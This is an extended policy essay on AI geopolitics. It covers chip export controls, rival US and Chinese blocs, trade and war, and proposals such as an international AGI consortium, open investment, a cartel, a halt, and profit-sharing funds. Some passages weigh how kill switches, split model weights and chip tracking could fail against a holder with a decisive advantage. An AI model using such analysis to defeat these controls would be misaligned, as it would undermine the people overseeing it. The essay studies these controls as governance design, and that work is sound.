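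Some preparations make sense on either view. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however the race goes, instead of trying to win it or slow it down. That would mean making the AI industry harder to cripple and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Backup data centres and better ways to trace a cyberattack pose little threat to anyone, so they can reduce a rival's hope of a successful attack without increasing its fear. But private companies have little reason to pay for protection against a war that their competitors aren't preparing for.

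## A world divided into rival AI blocs

The United States and China could stay at peace and still stop sharing chips, models and research. Each might then lead a group of states that buys its technology, follows its rules and treats the other side's progress as a threat. Parts of this division already exist, but the two sides are far from separate. In late 2026 developers around the world were using Chinese models, and Chinese companies were still running many American chips.

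### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions covered shipping chips to China but not renting them over the internet, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without violating the controls. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the chip research firm's findings.

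Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the rule targets companies based in the more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including Iran and North Korea. Data centres and chip exporters must find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Exporters also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary considers buyers there more likely than most to pass the chips on. The five countries have about 600 million people, and none is an American adversary. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), and companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end the access.

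SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China despite the controls. That is about 30 per cent of the maximum capacity Amazon has agreed to supply to Anthropic. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train their models at home and use foreign data centres mainly to run them. The developers would then need more Chinese chips, so tighter American controls would also give China's chipmakers more customers.

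Diplomacy partly determines how strict the controls are. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions in one suspected smuggling case to avoid a "blow up" with China. Bills in Congress would require the government to track AI chips and push the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Both countries make machines that advanced chip factories need, so the United States can't enforce its controls alone.

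### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The table combines details from Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, and AsiaOne (2026), *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; AI agents for defence and critical information infrastructure |
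| Possible restriction | Models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities |
| Simplified licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| No control | Use through a website, an app or a programming interface; technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports 14 additions to China's list of banned exports and 26 to its list of restricted ones. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The official announcement, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also requires them to register if a foreign buyer takes control of a company that owns a listed technology. Beijing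 would therefore find out if an American company tried to buy a Chinese start-up that owns one.

The draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models online but regulates running copies abroad, which Beijing wants to oversee more closely, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains. China could later withdraw online access but not the copies.

Chinese developers have kept releasing models so far. Six days after the proposal, an account linked to state television announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration. It said AI companies could carry on "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Raschka dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, after the proposal, and Franzen puts the model at 3 trillion parameters, well above the draft's threshold. The Straits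 Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but is "making clear that it can". AsiaOne reports that by July officials had already talked with large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

Foreigners can lose access to American models too. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later lifted the restriction, but a foreign company that had built its products on either model would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

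### Separate markets and national computing programmes

The European Union's AI Act limits what enters its market, while American and Chinese export controls limit what leaves theirs. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test general-purpose AI models, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law applies to developers from every country, and a developer can keep its access by complying, so it doesn't separate blocs in the way that a chip ban does. It can still divide the market if companies decide that complying is too much trouble. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld from the EU an open model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The law could also make the market more uniform, if developers find it easier to follow European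 rules everywhere than to maintain two versions of a model.

The division between American and Chinese customers is much deeper. Companies need the Chinese government's approval to offer chatbots to the public in China, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve customers there. Since 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies in other countries that are majority-owned by Chinese owners.

Many governments have responded by buying their own computing power. In 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. India assembled over 38,000 AI processors for its researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices, and Britain opened a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

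These programmes can move a country from using a foreign service to commanding compute, which is a higher degree of access. They protect its researchers from a cloud company that raises prices or cancels a contract. They give less protection against the American government, because most of the chips come from American companies. A country that lost its licence could keep using the chips it already had, but those would fall further behind newer ones each year.

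### What duplication does to monopoly

If two blocs each build their own chips, models and data centres, no single company or government can easily control AI everywhere. A developer that wins every customer in the American bloc still faces Chinese developers that it can't buy, undercut or cut off. But the division can also make monopoly more likely inside each bloc.

The earlier example of a natural monopoly shows why. A model cost $10 billion to train and $1 per unit to run, and the whole world wanted 10 billion units. Suppose customers will pay $5 a unit and developers can't sell outside their own bloc.

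| Market | Demand | Average cost with one developer | Developers that can break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided world | 10 billion units | $2.00 | 4 |
| Bloc with half the demand | 5 billion | $3.00 | 2 |
| Bloc with 30 per cent | 3 billion | $4.33 | 1 |
| Bloc with 20 per cent | 2 billion | $6.00 | 0 |

Two equal blocs still have four developers between them, but each customer can choose from only two. The smallest bloc in the table can't support even one developer unless its government provides $2 billion to cover the loss. The government may consider that a fair price for independence, but a developer that depends on a subsidy and has no domestic competitor is likely to be close to the government that pays it. A rival model on the other side of a closed border does little to guard against a coup or an unaccountable company at home.

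Division protects against a world monopoly only while the blocs stay roughly level, because it also makes it harder for a bloc that falls behind to catch up. Today a developer that falls behind can hire people from the leader, read published research and learn from the leader's products. A developer in a rival bloc would lose much of this access, so a lead of three months could grow instead of shrinking if the software feedback loop is strong. On Davidson's argument, a bloc with more than half of world output could also outgrow the others more easily if it kept them from imitating its technology.

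### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries will have to get their best AI from abroad, and rivalry between suppliers can help them. In the 1950s India, which had joined neither side in the Cold War, got help building steel plants from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain. A government in a similar position today could use an offer from one side to bargain with the other for cheap models, training for its engineers and a local data centre.

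Models are a particularly cheap way to win influence, because a developer pays almost nothing when a foreign user runs its open weights. China has gained many users abroad through cheap and open models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Blocs that compete in this way could give poor countries wider access than a single world market would, at least for the two lowest degrees of access, which are using a service and running a copy.

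Compute is much more expensive to give away, and a supplier that shared ownership or rule-making would lose some of its power. Countries also gain most from being courted when they have something to offer, such as a big market, spare electricity, minerals or a useful location. A small, poor country may get a free chatbot but have very little say in how it works.

Taking offers from both sides may become difficult. Under the November rule, a Malaysian data centre that wants American chips has to check whether its customers are owned by Chinese companies, and may have to turn away those that are. China might naturally ask something similar of data centres that run its restricted models. Accepting one side's chips could then mean giving up the other side's business, and a country would lose most of its bargaining power once it had chosen.

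Open-weight models are the best protection against this, but their future partly depends on decisions made in Washington and Beijing. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes growing concern in Washington about the spread of Chinese open models. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that an American ban wouldn't stop developers elsewhere from using Chinese models and would put American researchers at a disadvantage. This seems right for a ban that applied only within the United States, but the effect on other countries would be more serious if the United States also made its chip licences conditional on avoiding Chinese models.

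Middle-sized countries could pool their money and train a model together. It would probably remain behind the frontier, but a reliable model that nobody else can withdraw might be enough for hospitals, schools and government offices. A few countries also control something that both blocs need, which gives them far more leverage than a country that can only threaten to buy elsewhere. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the world's memory for AI.

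### Whether trade keeps the peace

Countries that trade heavily with each other lose more if they fight, so one would expect a division into blocs to make war more likely. Researchers have tested this idea for decades and still disagree.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found that those whose economies depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes, ranging from threats of force to war. Katherine Barbieri (1996) studied the years 1870 to 1938 and found that close economic ties made such disputes more likely. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

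It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because companies avoid trading with a country they expect their own to fight. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) tried to separate the two and found that conflict reduced trade, but not that trade reduced conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade does reduce conflict once the analysis accounts better for countries' size and the distance between them. Because the result depends so much on how researchers set up the statistics, the average effect of trade on conflict is probably not very large.

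A study by the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008) found that between 1950 and 2000, two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded a lot with everyone else. This is probably because a country with many trading partners has less to lose from a war with any one of them. Countries in rival blocs trade less with the other bloc and more within their own, so on this evidence both changes raise the risk of war between the blocs.

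The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders' expectations about future trade affect the risk of war more than the current amount of trade does. A country that depends on imports will keep the peace if it expects them to continue, but may fight if it expects to lose them. In 1941 Japan was getting most of its oil from the United States, and it attacked Pearl Harbor about four months after the United States cut off the supply. If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time may be while the blocs are separating, when each still needs the other's goods but doubts that it will keep getting them. China could be in that position with advanced chips until its own are good enough.

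The bargaining model helps to show how much ending trade could matter. In the two-year example from the previous section, a country whose chance of winning is about to fall from 60 to 10 per cent attacks if war would cost it less than 0.2. If war would cost it 0.25, including 0.1 in lost trade, it stays at peace. If the two countries have already stopped trading, war would cost it only 0.15, so it attacks. But ending trade changes the decision only when the cost of war was close to the threshold. Between countries that can destroy each other's cities, trade is a small part of what either would lose in a war.

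It could matter more in a limited conflict, most obviously one over Taiwan. American AI companies depend heavily on chips from TSMC's factories there, and a war could easily halt production. China can't buy the best of those chips, so it has less to lose, and some of its leaders might even welcome the damage to the American lead. New factories in the United States would reduce that temptation, but they would also leave the United States with less to lose from a war.

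### Agreements between blocs

Governments find it harder to agree on safety when they know little about each other's AI. Researchers who attend the same conferences and test each other's models can at least agree on what a dangerous result looks like. Separate hardware would also make it harder for inspectors to locate large training runs. If every large AI project used Nvidia chips, inspectors could get a fair idea from the sales records of where those runs could take place, but the records would not cover Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

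Hostile blocs have reached agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, yet they banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and limited their missiles in 1972. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026, amid the chip controls, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two blocs may even negotiate more easily than twenty independent AI powers would, if each bloc can control its members.

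These steps are modest, since a warning about an accident doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. The commentary on Kimi K3 warns that banning Chinese models could undo the progress in safety talks.

### Three futures from RAND

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, observes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. Much of the existing work consists of scenarios. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight, based on published work and 26 interviews. They chose the scenarios for their impact, not their likelihood, so the fact that half involve a single leader doesn't mean that outcome has a 50% chance.

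The scenarios differ in how centralised AGI development is, ranging from a single actor or small coalition to many actors. Expensive training and strict export controls push towards centralisation, while a discovery that made training cheap would push the other way. The scenarios also differ in whether AGI gives more power to the United States, to its adversaries or to neither, or whether development stops. These two factors affect each other, because a government that is afraid of losing may tighten controls and so change how many others can build AGI.

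"Cold War 2" is the scenario closest to rival blocs. The United States and China each try to deny the other research and resources, but both develop roughly equivalent AGI. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Each side tries to lock other countries into its own AGI. Autonomous ships and aircraft face each other around Taiwan and in the South China Sea. No power has a monopoly, and many countries would probably have some access, but the peace is fragile.

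In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States leads, with everyone else well behind. Once that lead is secure, war between blocs is less of a worry because no other bloc is equal to the United States. The period before then is more dangerous, because China would see the lead coming and have a reason to attack first. Once the United States was ahead, other countries' access would depend on what Washington chose to offer. Avoiding a monopoly would depend on whether American courts, voters and rival companies continued to restrain whoever ran the best AI.

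"The Corked Bottle" starts with several developers, as "Cold War 2" does. But a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development, according to geopolitic.ro's summary (2025). If AI always did what its controllers intended, something else would have to cause the halt, such as a terrorist attack with AI-designed weapons or a narrow escape from war. People would keep the AI they already had, and nobody would gain a monopoly on AGI during the halt. The halt would last only if each bloc could check that the other wasn't secretly continuing. Separate chips and closed laboratories would make this harder to check.

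Pavel and colleagues also mention a future in which the United States and its adversaries gain power together at the expense of everyone else. They don't give it a separate category, because one side usually gains more. For most countries, though, how far they fall behind both blocs may matter more than which bloc is slightly ahead. A safety agreement between the blocs could even widen that gap. Root suggests that shared dangers could lead the two powers to cooperate on nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI out of other hands. The 1968 nuclear nonproliferation treaty worked in a similar way. Most members agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five states kept theirs, promised to negotiate disarmament, and still have them nearly sixty years later.

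## Proposals for securing all three conditions together

An agreement between the leading powers might prevent a war over AI and still leave most people with little access and no say. Several writers have proposed arrangements that would deal with access, monopoly and conflict together. For each proposal, it helps to ask who would hold the strongest models, who could use them, what would stop the holder from breaking the deal, and whether that safeguard would still work once the holder was far stronger than everyone else.

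The table outlines answers to the first three questions. The fourth is the hardest, because lawsuits, trade sanctions and threats of war work only against someone they can still hurt.

| Proposal | Who holds the strongest models | Who may use them | What protects the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government's project | That government | Whoever it chooses | Its own courts and voters, and threats from other states |
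| A consortium modelled on Intelsat | A group of states, with the United States holding most votes | Members, and others through a restricted service | Special majorities, kill switches, divided model weights |
| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Customers, within the host government's rules | Company law and influential investors |
| AI cartel | The leading states and companies, separately | Members on better terms than outsiders | Audits and exclusion from trade |
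| Negotiated halt | Whoever holds them when the halt begins | Much the same people as before | Inspections and tracking of chips |

### When an AGI project becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board in charge of the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system. It could also hand power back, but only if it chose to.

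Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could stop it. Only other countries could stop a government project, by threatening war or withholding the machines that chip factories need. A group of governments would be harder still to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries outside.

A coalition is therefore the kind of project most able to become a world government, but Forethought also considers it the safest kind to hold that position. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist. A project run by the United States alone would be less bureaucratic and easier to keep secret, but if a president seized control of it, there would be no partners to resist. This argument holds only if the partners keep real power over the project after it succeeds.

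Forethought would limit the coalition to democracies. One of its arguments is that going from a single ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. It also cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

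The argument about numbers gives a reasonable rough measure of how many moral views would be represented, but it is a poor guide to how the project would treat the billions of people it left out, who would have no vote to protect them. Forethought's main answer is to give excluded countries large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly because frightened outsiders might steal the models or bomb the data centres.

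Forethought also wants each country's share of the votes to stay fixed. If votes followed population, a government could gain power by creating digital citizens or by having robots raise enormous numbers of children. But fixed shares could eventually bear no relation to where people live, which is one reason Forethought wants the first arrangement to expire after a set period.

### A consortium modelled on Intelsat

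Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows how a dominant country can share control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under an interim agreement. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent if members still disagreed after 60 days. That was the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe alone could only delay these decisions.

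In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The network covered the world by 1969, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system.

The United States did give up control, as it had expected to. But everyone had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it was willing to trade later influence for a quick start. Its armed forces had their own satellites anyway. Forethought accepts that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead to grow, and a strong software feedback loop would make that lead grow.

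Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a detailed plan, which it describes as work in progress and supports only tentatively. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that matter to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The plan leaves out Taiwan so that China could more easily join later as an ordinary member. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries "in good standing" would share 10 per cent, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

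Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies and individuals would have no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. The biggest decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

The founders' consent matters because the United States could otherwise reach two-thirds of the votes by itself in some cases. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 per cent, and only shares with votes counted, the United States would have at least 52 of the other 77, or 67.5 per cent. The draft treaty attached to the plan mentions the two-thirds of votes but omits the founders' consent, so a government that signed it as written might have no way to restrain the United States.

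Countries outside the consortium would be in good standing if they didn't attack members and didn't train models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. They would get cheap but restricted use of the consortium's AI, and could trade in products made with it. They would also share 10 per cent of the profits, half divided equally among them and half according to population. If about 180 countries outside the founding group qualified, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 1 per cent of the profits. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the people, would receive 52 per cent, though it would also have paid for about half of the project.

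Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

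These measures could work well before anyone has superintelligence, but they look much weaker afterwards. Engineers with physical control of a data centre might disconnect its kill switch. A model's weights must also be usable wherever it runs, which half the time would be on American soil. Forethought's 2025 study leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

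Forethought wants the founders to make sure that the AI isn't loyal to any one country or person, and this may be the plan's best protection. If the AI reliably followed the consortium's rules, a government that seized the data centres would have to retrain it before using it against the other members. That would take time and might leave evidence. But the founders would have to agree on the rules in advance, including who interprets them in a dispute.

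The allies would also have to insist on these terms early. The Dutch could threaten to withhold lithography machines while American companies still needed more chips, but that threat would be much weaker once the United States had enough chips to build AGI. China might well refuse to join a project in which the United States held most of the votes. The consortium would then be one bloc's project, and China would have the same reasons as before to race or attack it.

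### Shares that anyone can buy

In 2025, Bostrom proposed open global investment, which wouldn't need a new international body. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. This arrangement already partly exists, because many people can buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic.

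Bostrom defends the fairness of this model with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If Americans, who make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, shared a national AGI project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92.

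So a national project could be even less equal than the stock market, and public ownership is not necessarily more inclusive. But both figures are extremely high, and they measure the distribution of money better than the distribution of control. Anthropic's founders, for example, still control the company. Under Bostrom's full model, foreign governments could buy a large voting stake, with any one country holding up to perhaps 20 per cent. That would be a big change for the US government, which now restricts Chinese companies even from renting advanced chips abroad.

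Bostrom expects property rights to protect the deal because many powerful people would own shares and would resist a government that tried to take them. The company could also put data centres in several countries and give each government a digital key for sending regular approval signals. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed at least four signals to keep running, any six countries could shut them down by withholding theirs.

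This could make an ordinary nationalisation much more expensive. But shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage, or a government that had taken it over, could ignore the courts. After the 1917 revolution, for example, Russia's new government nationalised foreign investors' companies and refused to pay the old regime's debts. Bostrom intends the model for the years before full superintelligence and hopes that people will have worked out something better by then.

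### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" with the narrower aim of keeping military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They argue that arms control works badly for AI because the same model can plan deliveries or air strikes, and because inspectors would need to see so much of a country's software that they would learn its military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections have less of this problem, since a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

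Governments can sometimes make the military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could likewise run on special chips and separate networks, carry a digital mark and keep a record of its reasoning that auditors could follow. The leading states and companies would agree on these standards and sell military AI only to buyers who adopted them.

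They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it stood to lose $600 million a year if other countries shut it out of regulated markets. Governments are also big customers for AI and could refuse to buy from companies outside the cartel.

A weakness of the plan is that anyone cheating would leave off the mark. Inspectors would then have to find unmarked military AI among civilian systems, the same task that made arms control so hard before. The marks would help more against gradual, careless mixing of military and civilian AI than against a government determined to hide a weapon.

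The cartel also does little for the other conditions. It would give outsiders worse terms than members, and it could protect today's leading companies from new competitors. It would not stop a ruler from using properly marked military AI at home. On the fourth question, Vaynman and Volpe say that a cartel can work only if a secret lead would be short and not very valuable, and that it would fail if the first country to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries.

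### A negotiated halt

A halt deals with the fourth question differently, by trying to prevent anyone from becoming far stronger than others. The United States, China and other capable countries would agree to limit the size of training runs, track advanced chips and ban research towards superintelligence. People could still use existing AI, which would keep getting cheaper. Companies behind the frontier could advance up to the limit, so today's leads would shrink.

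Dickens prefers a halt over a plan to give everyone steadily better personal AI, because both would need similar monitoring and enforcement, possibly including remote switches in every data centre.

The limit would have to fall over time. If better algorithms kept tripling the value of compute each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate they do now, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 1/243 as many in five years, or about 4 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would then need to look for much smaller projects, which are easier to hide. A ban on research would slow these improvements, but checking what people are working out in their heads is much harder than checking how many chips they own.

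A cheat would also gain a larger lead during a halt than the leader gains in an open race. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, a year of progress put the leader eight times ahead of a rival that was also improving, but it would put a cheat 68 times ahead if everyone else had stopped. The cheat would need many chips to progress that fast, so tracking chips is probably the most important part of any halt.

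If a halt simply expired, the countries with the most chips would start racing again from where they had stopped. A halt would be more useful if governments used it to build something like the consortium while no country was yet in a position to refuse. But governments that no longer shared a fear of losing control of AI would have to agree to a halt mainly out of fear of each other.

*A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes growing opposition to data centres in the United States, where Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, both called in 2026 for a halt to new building. A national or state moratorium might slow American companies, but it wouldn't bind anyone abroad, and companies could keep improving their models in their existing data centres.

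### Payments, assets and votes

Even a peaceful world with several AI developers could leave most people poor, so other proposals concern who gets the profits. They differ a lot in how easily someone could take the benefit away. A government can stop a monthly payment with one decision, but it has to find an asset before seizing it, and the owner can live on the asset in the meantime. A vote lets people resist before they lose anything, as long as officials respect the result.

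Alaska shows the difference between a payment and an asset. The state saves part of its oil income in a fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022 a person, and the state's supreme court later ruled the cut legal.

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. Suppose a company promised half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $3.2 trillion in a year would give away $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person alive.

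Companies might agree to this fairly easily because most of them don't expect to pay. But a company would have to keep the promise only after becoming richer than any in history. Courts could probably still enforce the contract if the company were merely rich, but they would have to rely on its goodwill if it had a decisive strategic advantage.

Proposals for public funds that would own AI shares advanced in 2026. In June, Sanders called for the American public to own half of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), according to *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026). He later introduced a bill to create the fund, and *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values the proposed stake at $7 trillion. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 per cent supported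 making companies hand over half their stock. In Britain, Byrne, an MP, proposed a National AI Dividend Fund.

A fund worth $7 trillion would hold about $20,000 for each American. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get roughly $800 a year. If everyone in the world owned the fund, each person would get about $34 a year. So a national fund could noticeably help the citizens of a country with large AI companies, but it would do nothing for people in Kenya or Bangladesh unless their governments bought shares too.

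Cameron objects that technology companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's oil industry. An oil field stays where it is, for example, while an AI company's customers can leave within months. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a government stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns half of a company has a reason to protect it from rivals, which could make a monopoly more likely.

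The other problem is who would cast the votes if the fund's shares carried them. The public could in principle use those votes to restrain a company's leaders, and Wilkins and Tucker argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026) that critics of government stakes overlook civic benefits of this kind. But if the president appointed the person who voted the shares, the president would gain legal control over companies that might otherwise refuse an order. Independent trustees, some of them chosen by opposition parties, would make such control harder to gain.

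Shares held in people's own names would be harder for a president to use, though poor people may have to sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few investors ended up owning much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but a family that urgently needed money for an operation would find it cruel.

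Basic income is the simplest scheme, and it would reach people who have no savings and don't know how to invest, but it is also the easiest to stop. A person who lived entirely on it might be afraid to join a protest if the government could cut off payments to people it disliked. A reserve that each person owned outright, even enough to live on for only a year, would make that threat much less frightening.

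Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested in 2024 that, instead of money, people might receive a share of computing power that they could use, sell or give away. Guaranteed compute would help to keep power balanced where cash might not, because people would still have it when compute was too scarce to buy. But if the compute sits in a company's data centre, the company can switch it off. Chips that a town or co-operative keeps on site are harder to take away, though they need electricity and fall behind newer ones within a few years. The guarantee would therefore have to include replacements, and whoever supplied them would have some power over everyone else.

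All these distinctions matter less as the strongest actor gets stronger. Searching every home for chips or confiscating millions of small shareholdings is expensive today, but an AI workforce could do either cheaply.

### Why abundance might make fighting a bad bet

If no safeguard is certain to hold against a superintelligent opponent, the gain from breaking the deal matters a lot. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that this gain would be surprisingly small. His talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018) describes "Paretotopian" futures, in which almost everyone ends up much better off than today and so has a reason to aim for them.

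The argument depends on diminishing returns. Economists often assume that how well off someone is rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. If the world's total resources are *Q*, then moving from half of them to all of them adds

log *Q* − log(*Q*/2) = log 2

The extra gain from taking everything rather than sharing is the same whether *Q* is today's economy or one a thousand times larger. But the value of growth, compared with today, keeps rising with *Q*. So the more the economy grows, the smaller that extra gain is compared with what a country would get by sharing.

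To put numbers on this, suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources, and AI will multiply the total by *G*. If they share, each gains log *G*. If one fights and wins, it gains log 2*G*. If it loses, it is left with what it has today and gains nothing. Fighting is worth it only if the risk of losing is below

log 2 / log 2*G*

The table also shows the result for a country with linear utility, to which the thousandth planet is worth as much as the first.

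| Growth in total resources | Highest risk worth taking, logarithmic utility | Highest risk worth taking, linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 63% | 75% |
| 2 times | 50% | 67% |
| 10 times | 23% | 53% |
| 1,000 times | 9% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% | 50% |

With growth of 50 per cent, a country with logarithmic utility should fight even if it will probably lose. With thousandfold growth, a 10 per cent risk of losing is enough to make sharing the better choice. If defeat would also destroy all but a thousandth of what the country has now, a 5 per cent risk is enough.

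Drexler thinks relative wealth could stay as it is, with billionaires building starships and the poorest people having only orbital spacecraft. The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which shares the talk's title, adds that the logarithm probably understates how quickly extra money loses value, because most people care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million.

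However, the essay acknowledges that this depends on leaders seeing the whole expansion as one decision. Thousandfold growth is about ten doublings. According to the table, a leader who looked only one doubling ahead would accept a 50 per cent risk of losing each time, and so might fight at any of the ten steps.

### Status, endless goals and a last scramble

Abundance doesn't increase the supply of everything people fight over, since there will be only one most powerful country and only one Taiwan. Drexler accepts that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. He hopes that purely defensive weapons could keep unequal countries safe from each other, but such weapons don't yet exist. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* notes that a lottery is the standard answer when two groups claim the same holy site, but that nobody has explained how to set one up and enforce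 it. The losing group would have good reason to reject the result if it were strong enough to do so.

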